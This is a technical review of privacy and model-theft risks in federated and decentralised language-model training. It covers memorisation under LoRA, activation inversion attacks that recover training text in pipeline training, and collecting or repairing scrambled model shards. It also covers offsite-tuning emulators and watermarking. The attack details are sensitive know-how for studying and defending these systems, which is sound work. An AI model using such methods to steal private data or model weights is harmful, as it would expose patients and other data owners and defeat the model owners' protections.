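In 2021, Thakkar and colleagues found that a next-word predictor with 1.3 million parameters memorised much less under federated than centralised training. The smallest Llama model in these tests is roughly a thousand times as large.

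Bossy and colleagues made the comparison with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Three simulated clients each held a different set of medical questions and answers, with real patient records mixed in. Of these records, 30% appeared ten times and the rest once. The clients trained for five rounds. For the centralised version, the researchers pooled the same data.

Federated training generally led to less memorisation than centralised training with the same fine-tuning method. Llama 2 7B was an exception and memorised slightly more under federated training. With full fine-tuning, the federated models still reproduced the repeated records at rates the researchers called "alarmingly high".

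The setup of the comparison also somewhat favours federation. Thakkar and colleagues found that averaging suppresses memorisation best when clients hold different kinds of data, as the clients did here. Each client also had its own learning rate, while the centralised run used a single rate, so averaging may not explain the whole difference. Federation seems to reduce memorisation a little, but not enough for a hospital to rely on it.

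### LoRA and memorisation

Fine-tuning with LoRA made a bigger difference in the same experiments, cutting memorisation in the federated models by up to a factor of ten at nearly the same accuracy. After five rounds, Llama 3.2 3B answered 56.4% of medical questions correctly with LoRA and 57.8% with full fine-tuning. LoRA reduced memorisation greatly in Llama 2 7B but much less in Mistral 7B, which Bossy and colleagues suspect is due to the models' different attention designs.

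The protection depends on the rank. The next table shows exact reproduction by Llama 3.2 3B after centralised training.

| LoRA rank | Records seen once | Records repeated ten times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37.4% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

Raising the rank from 16 to 128 did not improve accuracy, but it allowed the model to reproduce more than a third of the repeated records. Using a low rank is therefore an easy precaution, as is removing duplicates before training.

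Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, also found that LoRA reduces memorisation in centralised training. In their tests, larger models and repeated data did not increase memorisation under LoRA as they do under full fine-tuning. Bossy and colleagues found that model size and repetition still affect memorisation under LoRA, and suggest that the GPT-2 models in the earlier tests were too small to show these effects. Their results with repeated records support their finding about repetition.

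Guo and colleagues were less positive about LoRA. At rank 32, their 1B and 3B models leaked little but also learned little. Leakage rose soon after training began in the 13B model and later in the 8B model. Part of the disagreement may come from the learning rate, since a rate that is too low would explain why the small models learned so little. Guo and colleagues list rates of 0.00003 to 0.00005 and no separate setting for LoRA, while Bossy and colleagues searched for the best LoRA rate between 0.00005 and 0.001.

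LoRA also doesn't stop a determined attacker when training is long. Rashid and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA at rank 16, and their attacker recovered up to 142 of 200 canaries. Each client made five passes over its data in every round it joined, compared with five passes in total in the experiments by Bossy and colleagues.

### Other defences against extraction

Guo and colleagues tried three other defences and plotted leakage against training loss. Each text was used only once, so the loss is a reasonable measure of how well the models predicted new text. However, they did not test the models on any practical task.

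Adding noise to the gradients, as in differential privacy, substantially reduced leakage but raised the loss. The smallest amount of noise gave a better model than the next level up, but more leakage. A penalty for moving too far from the original model had a similar effect on the 3B model, which leaked less as the penalty grew but fit the data poorly. Starting from a safety-trained version of Llama 8B also reduced leakage, though the attack that compares rounds still extracted text.

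Rashid and colleagues report exact figures for the 125 sensitive Enron passages. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a smaller epsilon means a stricter privacy limit.

| Defence | Passages reconstructed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 62.4 |
| Removing secrets by pattern | 41 | 55.3 |
| Damping 500 "privacy neurons" | 38 | 68.3 |
| Both of these | 29 | 69.5 |
| Differential privacy, epsilon 8 | 46 | 74.8 |
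| Differential privacy, epsilon 2 | 29 | 87.7 |
| Encrypted aggregation | 64 | 67.3 |

Encrypting the updates hardly helped, because the attacker reads the shared model rather than anyone's update. Removing secrets before training offered the best trade-off, although the search patterns caught them in only 47% of the passages. Damping reduces the activity of the neurons that contribute most to predicting known secrets, so the client has to know which passages to protect. Combining removal and damping matched the stricter privacy setting with a much smaller increase in perplexity, but it does not guarantee protection for secrets that the client overlooked.

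Goldfish loss can also reduce copying of training data by leaving some tokens out of the loss, so the model never learns complete passages. When Bossy and colleagues left out about one token in three during LoRA fine-tuning, close copies of repeated records fell from 29% to 4% and accuracy stayed at 55%. In another test, very strict gradient clipping reduced close copies from 42% to 9%, again without lowering accuracy, but clipping does little against gradient inversion.

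### Sharing separately trained modules

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), avoids repeated updates (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025). Each data owner starts from the same public model, trains an extra module, called an expert, on private data, and then shares the finished expert. A router in the combined model chooses which experts process each token, and anyone running the model can leave an expert out.

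This removes the gradients that an attacker could invert, but the expert's weights can still contain private text, and they aren't diluted by averaging with other owners' weights. Shi and colleagues tested extraction with 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens. They counted a document as extracted if at least one continuation was 90% similar to the original.

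The public model had an extraction rate of 0.1% even though it had not trained on the mathematics data, because some text is predictable without training on it. The rate was 1.6% for an ordinary model trained further on that data and 0.7% for the combined FlexOlmo model, so the modular design roughly halved extraction. The researchers regard these rates as an upper bound for their datasets, since the mathematics set was the smallest and its expert trained on it three times.

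The test did not cover an attacker who has the weights and switches off the other experts, and the lower rate may not hold in that case. An average over mathematics documents is also weak evidence about rare secrets such as phone numbers. If the 0.7% rate applied to a million patient records, it would amount to 7,000 of them. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy before sharing them.

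## Models split by layers: leakage of data and of weights

Ordinary federated training gives every client a full copy of the model. When participants split a model by layers, each holds only one shard and sees only the numbers that enter and leave it. The split protects the weights better than the data. A participant in the middle of the chain can reconstruct most of the training text, but it needs all the other shards to get a working model.

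### How pipeline training works

Suppose a model has 32 layers and four participants hold eight each. The first turns a batch of text into activations and sends them to the second, which runs its layers and passes the result on. The last participant computes the loss. Gradients then travel back along the chain. Each participant receives the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it sent, updates its own weights, and passes back the gradient for the activations it received.

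This is pipeline training, and each block of layers is a stage. The gradients of the weights stay on the machine that computed them.

Data centres use pipelines for models that don't fit on one machine. For example, Meta combined a pipeline with three other ways of dividing the work when it trained the largest Llama 3 on 16,384 processors (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*).

The version with one client and one server is usually called split learning. The client keeps its text and runs the first layers, and the server runs the rest. If the server also computes the loss, it needs the correct next tokens, which for a language model are the training text shifted by one place. Some designs therefore give the client both ends of the model (the head and the tail) and leave the server only the body, as *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) describes.

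### An 8.6-billion-parameter model trained by strangers

The best-documented case of strangers jointly training a model split by layers is a run by the research company Pluralis. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, it trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens of public web text. Avraham and colleagues report that 176 outside operators contributed 330 machines connected over the internet, with about 60 taking part at any one time. The model's 32 layers were divided into seven stages, and several machines held copies of each stage.

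For the same computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a data-centre baseline. Its loss stayed slightly above that of a centralised reference run, which covered only the first 27,000 of the run's 60,000 steps. Pluralis had trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model in 2025. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* also lists a 13-billion-parameter run from September 2026, a shorter test of a new design in which machines pass activations directly to one another. In the earlier run, separate coordinating machines had relayed the activations.

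Pluralis could have assembled the full model, because its own machines served all seven stages and saved checkpoints. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but this was true only of the contributors, who could join just the five middle stages. The run put no private data at risk, since the training text was public.

### Why activations give away the text

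An activation can hold far more bits than are needed to identify a token. Identifying one of the 128,256 tokens in the Pluralis model's vocabulary takes 17 bits. The model's activations had 5,120 numbers per token, which the system compressed a hundredfold before sending. The remaining 51 or so numbers still took up about 1,600 bits, and the receiver could reconstruct the full activation from them without loss.

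A transformer's design also helps preserve the text. Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the original embedding remains part of the sum.

An attacker who knows the weights of the earlier layers can recover the text by trial and error. If the model is a decoder, the attacker can work from left to right, as DAGER does. The attacker runs every vocabulary entry through the earlier layers as a possible first token, keeps the one whose activation matches, then repeats this for each later token. A 100-token text takes at most 13 million trials. Unlike the gradients that DAGER uses, activations arrive separately for each token, so a larger batch offers no protection.

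A participant in the middle of the chain doesn't have the current weights of the earlier layers. In fine-tuning, however, it often has the public model that training started from, whose weights are a close substitute.

### The Activation Inversion Attack

Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, measured how close that substitute is by comparing the activations for the same text before and after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was almost 1 in the early layers and above 0.5 in the later ones.

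In their attack, the attacker first runs public text through the public model, up to the layer where its own shard begins, and stores each passage with its activations. It then trains a second language model to turn activations back into text. This attack model takes activations in place of embeddings, so it has no embedding table. The attacker then feeds it the activations that arrive during the real training. The attacker follows the protocol throughout, so the other participants see nothing unusual.

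Dai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL, Bloom-7B1 and Llama 3 8B, each split into six stages, with the attacker at the third stage. They trained for five epochs to move the activations as far as possible from those of the public model. They trained the attack model on Wikipedia articles. The private texts were web pages, scientific papers, text from the Pile, a mixed collection, and invented personal records.

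On the first three datasets, ROUGE-1 was 0.88 to 0.98 and ROUGE-2 was 0.78 to 0.95. On the personal records, ROUGE-1 was 0.80 to 0.84. The table shows how often the attack recovered a personal detail with every letter and digit correct, ignoring spaces and punctuation.

| Detail | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Street address | 56% | 57% | 41% |
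| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Fax number | 25% | 48% | 20% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| Random 32-digit identifier | 17% | 4% | 10% |

The researchers also tried to extract the same details by prompting the fine-tuned models. Even when the prompt contained the rest of a person's record, they recovered at most 18% of email addresses and 1% of phone numbers, and nothing from Llama. Reading activations works much better because it doesn't depend on what the model has memorised.

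The attack weakened when the attacker was further along the chain, though the output still revealed part of the text. Model size made little difference, but the attack model needed the same architecture as the victim. When Dai and colleagues used the Mistral or Qwen architecture to attack Bloom and Llama, the perplexity of the output rose from at most 17 to between 135 and 7,400. This requirement is a weak safeguard, because a participant can usually recognise the architecture from the layers it holds.

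A more serious limit is that the attack needs a public starting model. When participants train a model from random weights, no public model produces similar activations, so the published attack has nothing to train on. A participant who had previously held the first stages could use those instead, so stealing weights can also help an attacker steal data.

### Noise, rounding and the gradients that come back

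One defence is to add random noise to activations before sending them. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on models split between participants for inference rather than training, a setting in which they exchange the same kind of activations. More noise reduced the attack's accuracy only slightly but severely damaged the generated text. This is probably because the attacker only has to find the best match among known tokens, while the error passes through all the model's remaining layers.

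Rounding gave a similarly poor trade-off between protection and model performance. The attack remained highly accurate when activations were rounded to 8 bits per number. Rounding to 4 bits sharply reduced the attack's accuracy but raised the model's perplexity to 28.3, which the paper describes as severe damage.

A defence that covers only the activations also leaves the gradients exposed. Suppose the client's tail is just the output layer, and the server receives the gradient for the final vector hᵢ at position i. That gradient is

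∂ℓ/∂hᵢ = Σᵥ (pᵢ(v) − tᵢ(v)) uᵥ

where uᵥ is the output table's row for token v, and the factor in brackets is the same prediction error as in the embedding table's gradient. Only the correct next token has a negative factor, so a server that knows the output table can often identify it. A longer tail makes this harder.

*LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) cites an audit by Politis and Pappas of a real two-machine training system. The system's privacy check on forward messages had missed leakage through the returned gradient. *From Prompts to Responses* notes that existing defences mostly protect the head and do little against attacks through the tail.

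Published attack success rates are hard to compare because they depend on which messages the attacker sees, which weights it knows and how much public text it has. *LLM-Attack Suite* warns that a defence can appear effective when the attack would have failed without it. The suite lets compatible attacks run on the same recorded messages, and *VFLAIR-LLM* (2025) offers a common benchmark for attacks and defences in split models.

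### Collecting every shard by rejoining

One shard is of little use on its own, but a participant can leave, rejoin under another name and receive a different one. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, calculated how quickly this would give an attacker the whole model. Their calculation uses these quantities:

- S is the number of stages, and R is the number of copies of each stage.
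- p is the share of all available machines that the attacker controls.
- T is the number of time steps, with the protocol assigning machines to stages at random in each.

In one time step, the attacker misses a given stage with probability (1 − p)^R, because each of its R copies has to go to someone else. The probability of missing it in all T steps is (1 − p)^(RT). The probability of collecting all S stages is therefore

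[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S ≈ (pRT)^S

The approximation is good only when pRT is well below 1, and it has to be capped at 1.

Suppose the attacker controls one machine in a thousand, so p = 0.001, and there are eight stages with ten copies each. Under the exact formula, the attacker has a 2.6% chance of success after 100 steps, an even chance after about 250 and a 99% chance after about 670. The approximation already reaches 1 at T = 100, so it understates the number of steps needed. Even 670 steps is early in training, which may take many thousands of steps for a large model.

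In the Pluralis run, 106 of the 208 clients admitted, counted by internet address, came back at least once. A central service assigned each joining client to a middle stage that needed capacity and let it download that stage's weights while it waited in the queue. If the assignment had been random, a contributor would have needed about 11 admissions on average to see all five middle stages. It would still have lacked the first and last stages, which held 12 of the 32 layers. The weights also changed during training, so stages downloaded in different weeks would have fitted together imperfectly.

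### Making old shards useless

Long and colleagues propose changing the shards constantly so that copies from different times don't work together. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its result X by a matrix V, and the next stage begins by multiplying by a matrix U. For any invertible matrix T,

XVU = XV(TT⁻¹)U = X(VT)(T⁻¹U)

The first participant replaces V with VT, and the second replaces U with T⁻¹U. The activations passing between them change, but the model's output stays the same. Both participants then delete T and repeat the process with a new random matrix at the next time step.

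To illustrate the effect with single numbers, let V be 3 and U be 2, so their product is 6. The next table shows three transforms applied in turn.

| Time step | T | V | U | V × U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 120 | 0.05 | 6 |

An attacker who combines V from step 1 with U from step 3 gets 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. To correct this, the attacker must multiply by 8, the product of the transforms at step 2 (2) and step 3 (4). The attacker knows the second transform because it took part in step 3, but it doesn't know the first. In a model with d = 2,048, that missing factor is a matrix of about four million numbers.

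Long and colleagues call this missing factor the bridge matrix. For shards from steps t and t′, it is

T(t + 1) T(t + 2) … T(t′)

If the steps are adjacent, the bridge is a single transform that the attacker has already seen, so the protocol makes newcomers wait two steps before joining.

Transformers add a complication because each layer carries its input forward and adds it to its output. The protocol has to place a matrix on that path as well, and this matrix depends on the transforms at both ends of the stage. Long and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs all the shards from within three consecutive time steps. That gives it 3R chances at each stage, and there are T − 2 such periods, so the probability of success is

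1 − {1 − [1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S}^(T − 2) ≈ (T − 2)(3pR)^S

In the example this is 98 × 0.03⁸, or about 6 in 100 billion.

The protection depends heavily on the attacker's share of the machines. If p is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the exact formula gives 0.2% after 100 steps and 88% after 100,000. With one transform every 30 seconds, 100,000 steps take about five weeks.

### What the transforms cost

Long and colleagues mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, so rounding errors build up slowly. After 10,000 transforms at 32-bit precision, the perplexity of Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B had changed by less than 0.01. At 16-bit precision, the models eventually became unusable unless the transforms were applied to a separate high-precision copy of the weights.

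When the Llama model was running inference, applying a transform every 30 seconds added 3% to the running time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory. During training, the method added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to memory. Three sizes of GPT-2 trained with orthogonal transforms finished within 0.01 of the loss they reached without them. These overheads are small, but all the experiments simulated the participants on one machine, so delays on a real network could be larger.

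The training tests used the Muon optimiser. The more common AdamW keeps an average of squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs that the protocol needs to transform that average correctly. Pluralis trained its 8.6-billion-parameter model with AdamW. Avraham and colleagues describe the transforms as an extension of their system and don't list them among the run's settings, so the run is not evidence that the protection works at that scale.

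### Repairing mismatched shards

An attacker with a full set of mismatched shards could try to repair the model by training it further. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B. The mismatched model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Reducing the perplexity to 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to reach that level from scratch, and reducing it to 17 took roughly 80%.

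These figures come from a severe case in which every layer was its own stage and mismatched its neighbours. A model split into eight stages would have only seven mismatched joins, with working blocks of layers between them. Long and colleagues don't report what it takes to repair such a model, but they mention that with only a few mismatches, the best learning rate was closer to that for ordinary fine-tuning, which may mean that less of the model needs relearning.

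An attacker could also freeze the shards and train only the missing bridge matrices. For seven joins at d = 2,048, the attacker would train about 29 million parameters instead of more than a billion. The paper reports no test of this, so the 60% figure applies to one kind of repair and is not a lower limit for all of them.

### Ways around the transforms

The transforms do not protect against a coalition that has a machine in every stage at once. Long and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an attacker has far fewer machines than the protocol uses. But a coalition needs only one machine per stage, or 8 of the 80 in the example, if it can get those machines assigned to different stages. In the Pluralis run, operators contributed nearly two machines each on average.

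The scheme also relies on participants deleting the transforms, but a dishonest participant can keep them unless it runs on special hardware. A machine that stays at stage 2 can record every transform at both of its boundaries. The attacker can then fit together a copy of stage 1 from one week and a copy of stage 3 from another. Four such machines, at stages 2, 4, 6 and 8, would cover all seven boundaries in the example, and a fifth could collect the remaining shards one at a time.

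The probability formula leaves this out because it assumes attackers know only the bridges between adjacent steps. Letting machines keep the stage they were first given, which is one of the paper's precautions, would make such recording easier. The method would recover a finished model exactly but work less well during training, when the collected shards also go out of date.

Long and colleagues consider an attacker who sees the same text pass through the model at two different times. The two sets of activations differ only by the bridge matrix, and the attacker can solve for that matrix given enough varied tokens. They regard this attack as impractical because the protocol sends inputs to random copies of the model, and they suggest checking for participants who send false activations to force a match.

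That answer is reasonable for training on a large dataset, but it is weaker once customers can use the model, because an attacker could pay for access and send the same passages on different days. If each stage has ten copies and the attacker hosts one, about one request in ten would reach the attacker's machine. The activations would be genuine, so a check for false activations would not detect the attack.

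Pluralis has a commercial interest in the result. All the researchers on the paper work there, and Alexander Long is its founder and chief executive, according to Weiss (2025), in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*. The paper argues that contributors can earn back the cost of training only if nobody can copy the model and run it elsewhere. The algebra is correct, and anyone can check it. The estimates of what theft would cost are less certain, because they come from attacks that the company designed and ran itself.

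If participants cannot extract a model, nobody can inspect its weights or disable them. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some safety evaluations and could help people who want to host harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants should jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use.

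## Tuning a model without giving clients its weights

Suppose a company wants several hospitals to adapt its best model to their patient records, but it won't share the weights and they won't share the records. One option is to split the model into scrambled shards, but this requires a chain of participants to be online for every training step. Another is to give each hospital a weakened copy of the model that is close enough to the original to train against but performs too poorly to be worth stealing. Xiao, Lin and Han proposed this in *Offsite-Tuning* (2023) for one owner and one client, and other researchers have since extended it to federations.

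### Offsite-tuning step by step

The owner first chooses a few layers for the client to train. In OPT-1.3B, an open language model with 24 layers, Xiao and colleagues used the first two and the last two. Papers on this method call these layers the adapter, but they are part of the original model, not small networks inserted into it. Training both ends worked much better than training the same number of layers at one end.

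The owner then compresses the 20 middle layers into an emulator. The simplest way is to drop most of them at even intervals. Keeping eight of the 20 leaves layers 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 19 and 22 of the original model. An owner with enough computing power can also train the emulator to imitate the layers it replaces, which is a form of distillation. Write E for the original middle layers, E* for the emulator and xᵢ for the vectors that enter them. The owner minimises

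(1/N) Σᵢ ‖E*(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖²

over N samples of public text.

The client trains the end layers while keeping the emulator frozen, and the owner then puts the tuned layers back around the original 20 layers. This works as long as the emulator passes back gradients that point in roughly the right direction, even if it is otherwise inaccurate.

The client also needs less computing power. When Xiao and colleagues combined the method with LoRA, training ran about 6.5 times faster than full fine-tuning and used less than a fifth of the memory.

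"Offsite-Tuning: Transfer Learning without Full Model" sets three conditions for success. The full model with the tuned layers must outperform the untuned full model, or tuning was pointless. It must perform nearly as well as a full model tuned directly on the data. It must also outperform the tuned emulator, because otherwise the client could just use the emulator and wouldn't need the owner's full model.

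### What the client still learns

The client gets the real weights of the end layers, which in OPT-1.3B are about a sixth of the weights that full fine-tuning would change. It also needs the embedding table and the output layer to process text.

The emulator can reveal much more. If the owner drops layers without distillation, the remaining layers are exact copies of the originals. Xiao and colleagues lacked the computing power to distil an emulator for OPT-6.7B, so they kept 18 of its 28 middle layers unchanged. Including the four end layers, a client in that experiment would hold 22 of the model's 32 layers.

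Clients can also see much of the architecture, including the vocabulary, the internal design of a layer and the hidden dimension (which outsiders can sometimes infer from a model's outputs anyway). Dropping layers does hide how many the original model had.

The protection therefore depends on the emulator performing poorly. Xiao and colleagues argue that the owner's property is safe because clients can't get acceptable performance from the emulator, even after tuning it.

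### CRaSh, ScaleOT and GradOT

Three later methods change how the owner builds the emulator. In *CRaSh*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023) noticed that neighbouring layers in large models often produce very similar vectors. Their method groups such neighbours and keeps only one layer from each group. During tuning, the client runs that layer several times to replace the missing ones. The owner doesn't need to do any extra training.

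*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) estimates each layer's importance by repeatedly swapping random sets of layers for small substitute networks and measuring how much the loss rises. The model's owner keeps the important layers and replaces some of the others with the substitutes. The owner then replaces each attention weight matrix in the remaining frozen layers with one of lower rank. This last step hurts the emulator far more than it hurts the tuning.

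Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, turned that observation into an explicit goal. They treat compression as adding an error δ to the weights. If g is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, the error changes the gradient by about Hδ and the loss by about g·δ. The method looks for the compression with the lowest score

‖Hδ‖₁ − λ g·δ

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. A low score means that the gradient barely changes while the loss goes up, so the emulator teaches well and performs badly. The number λ sets how much the owner cares about the second part. Because GradOT compresses the weights inside each layer and drops none, its emulator shows the client how many layers the original has.

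The table shows each method's average accuracy with OPT-1.3B on eight question-answering and sentence-completion tests. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the full model with the tuned layers and the tuned emulator.

| Method | Full model | Tuned emulator alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 42.5% | – | – |
| Direct tuning of the full model | 49.9% | – | – |
| Offsite-tuning, layers dropped | 46.5% | 43.2% | 3.3 |
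| Offsite-tuning, layers dropped, then distillation | 49.0% | 46.6% | 2.4 |
| CRaSh | 48.4% | 43.6% | 4.8 |
| ScaleOT | 49.9% | 46.2% | 3.7 |
| GradOT | 49.8% | 45.0% | 4.8 |

The best methods match direct tuning almost exactly, even though the client trains only four layers against a distorted copy of the rest. Protection is usually measured in these papers by how much better the trained layers perform in the full model than with the distorted copy, and that gap is only a few points.

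A better emulator improves tuning but also gives clients a more capable model. In the *Offsite-Tuning* experiments with GPT2-XL, distillation improved the full model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.7 to 14.9 and the emulator's from 30.5 to 17.6. ScaleOT lets the owner control this trade-off more directly through rank compression. On the same model, the version without rank compression raised the full model's score to 50.1%, only 1.6 points above the emulator's. Rank compression widened the gap to 4.3 points but lowered the full model's score by 0.8 points.

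### Extending the scheme to many clients

*FederatedScope-LLM* (2023) introduced FedOT, the first federated version. The server sends every client the same emulator at the start, the clients train the end layers, and the server averages the trained layers with FedAvg. The next table compares the results for LLaMA-7B with those of ordinary federated LoRA on the full model.

| Training method | Code | General language tasks | School maths |
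|---|---|---|---|
| Federated LoRA, full model at every client | 13.3% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| FedOT, 20% of middle layers dropped | 7.1% | 44.9% | 9.0% |
| One client alone, 20% dropped | 0.2% | 38.5% | 4.7% |
| FedOT, 50% of middle layers dropped | 0.2% | 37.0% | 3.0% |

Clients gained a lot from working together, but withholding part of the model from them made it much worse at coding. When the researchers dropped a fifth of the middle layers, the model lost nearly half of its coding score, even though each client still had about 26 of the 32 original layers. When they dropped half of the middle layers, the model could hardly write code at all.

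*FedBiOT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) addressed part of this problem. Clients train LoRA matrices only in the last few layers, and the server keeps distilling the emulator on public text between rounds so that it stays close to the changing model. With 20% of the layers dropped, LLaMA-2-7B solved 15.2% of the maths problems after FedBiOT and 10.2% after FedOT. The untuned model solved 13.4% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so FedOT had made the model worse.

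Retraining changes the emulator's exact weights, which Wu and colleagues also count as a gain in secrecy. But a client may well still hold close approximations of the owner's weights, because the emulator starts from the original layers and gets 500 distillation steps before federated training begins, with a few more each round. Wu and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved.

They suggest that clients use the tuned emulator for sensitive requests, such as drafting a petition, and the owner's full model for harder work. This limits the whole approach, since anyone who uses the full model has to send it their text. The emulator was a poor substitute in their maths test, solving under 4% of the problems. If the owner made it good enough for private use, clients would have less reason to use the full model.

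### The clients' data

Offsite tuning doesn't prevent updates from leaking client data. The model owner receives the trained layers and knows the emulator they were trained against, having built it. In the original scheme, however, the client sends its trained layers only once, after training on all its data, which makes the text hard to recover.

FedOT looks more exposed because its clients train the model's first two layers, which DAGER uses to reconstruct text. In the *FederatedScope-LLM* experiments, each client took 30 training steps between reports, with one example per step. If those examples average fewer than about 136 tokens, their total stays below LLaMA-7B's hidden dimension of 4,096, and a span check might succeed. FedBiOT should be harder to attack this way because its clients send only rank-8 LoRA matrices from the last layers. Neither paper tests an attack on the data, and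 Xiao and colleagues list the question as future work.

### FedProxy

In *FedProxy* (April 2026), Fan, Ma and colleagues argue that training only a few layers limits what a federation can learn. They replace the emulator and its end layers with a single small model, the proxy, and clients train all of its layers.

The owner makes the proxy by measuring how much each layer changes the vectors that pass through it:

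influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output

The server removes the model's least influential layers, typically half of the total. Clients train LoRA matrices in all the remaining layers. The server then combines the updates using a method that reduces conflicts between clients, and copies the tuned layers over their originals in the full model.

The table gives average accuracy for LLaMA2-7B with half the layers removed and four clients holding similar data. The first column covers four question-answering tests, and the second covers four tests from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

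| Model | Question answering | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, untuned | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Full model, tuned directly | 65.9% | 88.6% |
| Full model after FedOT | 47.7% | 58.3% |
| Full model after FedProxy | 59.4% | 80.4% |
| Proxy, untuned | 22.4% | 52.1% |
| Proxy, tuned | 42.6% | 86.0% |

FedProxy improves the full model far more than FedOT does, but it requires clients to train four times as many parameters. Most of the gain comes from training the whole proxy rather than from the new way of combining updates. In a separate test with eight clients with different tasks, plain FedAvg scored 68.1% overall and the full method scored 69.8%.

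The method protects the owner's model less well than the paper suggests. By the end of training, clients hold the tuned proxy, but Fan and colleagues use the untuned proxy's low scores as evidence that it reveals little about the owner's model. On GLUE, the tuned proxy beat the owner's improved model by more than five points, and with Mistral-7B it won by about one point. A client that needs the model for such tasks has no reason to return to the owner. The proxy also consists of the owner's real layers, so each client starts with about half of the secret weights. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces exposure without a formal guarantee.

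### Is the score gap a good measure of secrecy?

The gap depends heavily on the task. Xiao and colleagues also tried offsite tuning on two large image models and found almost no gap. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, EVA's emulator reached 99.5% and the full model 99.6%. They suggest that these tests are too easy to show a difference between a large model and a smaller one. That is probably right, but many commercial tasks are easy in the same sense, and an owner can't know in advance which tasks a client cares about.

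The comparison also leaves out how much the client has gained. Every tuned emulator in the OPT-1.3B table has a higher average score than the untuned full model. Much of the difference comes from WebQuestions, a set of factual questions on which the untuned model scored under 5% and the tuned emulators scored 22–28%. A client with a task like that already has a better model for it than the one the owner was protecting.

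The gap also doesn't reflect which weights the client holds. Two emulators can score the same even if one contains 22 original layers and the other contains only retrained ones. The measure also assumes that the client follows instructions and trains only the end layers. A dishonest client could train everything it has received, on as much public text as its computing budget allows. It might begin to repair the emulator by inserting networks similar to ScaleOT's substitute networks where it suspects that layers are missing, since the owner trains those substitutes on public text with the ordinary next-token loss.

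This weakness matters more for GradOT because it designs the emulator to score badly. A low score helps the owner only if the damage to the emulator is hard to undo, which the gap doesn't measure.

### Rebuilding the full model from an emulator

Xiao and colleagues left this question to future research in 2023. Zhang and colleagues discuss it briefly, regarding reuse of the remaining layers, as in CRaSh, as the most effective way to reconstruct the original model. They report that the tuned emulator still falls short of the untuned full model, but in their results it did better on three of the eight tests for each of OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B. Reusing layers also takes very little compute, and a serious attacker would add training.

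The main experiments in the later papers measure the score gap but don't test whether an attacker could rebuild or distil the full model. *FedProxy*, the most recent of these papers, mentions no such attack by anyone else. The security of emulators is therefore largely untested, so there is little evidence that releasing part of a valuable model this way is safe.

The obvious attack would use the access that clients normally have to the improved full model after tuning. A client could send it requests, collect the answers and train its emulator to reproduce them. The emulator's layers already approximate much of what the full model does, so the client would not be training from scratch.

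*Gecko* (2026) is about private use of a finished model, but it includes a similar test. The attacker could query the target model and had public data to train a copy. When the researchers hid only some neurons in the first two layers and exposed the remaining weights, the attack's accuracy at 5,000 queries was 43 to 44 percentage points higher than when they hid all the weights. The exposed part no longer worked properly by itself, but this did not indicate how much it would help an attacker.

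*VeilTune* (2026) shows that a client may not even need separate queries. It examines three protocols for tuning a private LoRA adapter, based on split learning and two kinds of encrypted computation. Each reveals some intermediate results to the data owner during training, and the data owner could use these to train its own copy of the adapter. In two of the protocols, the data owner saw only the model's output scores for its own inputs. Neither paper tested an emulator, but both make it harder to assume that a damaged copy is safe to hand out.

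All the tuning experiments with emulators and proxies used models with public weights and at most 13 billion parameters. A larger model might lose more when the owner drops layers, or its spare layers might make the loss easier to repair. Xiao and colleagues keep about a third of the middle layers. For GPT-3, that would be more than 50 billion parameters, too many for most hospitals to train against. An owner that can run the client's part in protected hardware may not need an emulator.

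### Proving theft with watermarks

An owner that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. One way is to train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret prompts. If a suspected service gives the same answers, it is probably running a copy. Researchers call these secret prompts and answers watermarks or fingerprints.

Someone who steals a model can try to remove its mark by training it further. In *FIT-Print* (2025), the owner registers a code and prepares test inputs that extract it from the model. The mark survived both further training meant to overwrite it and training by an attacker who knew the registered code.

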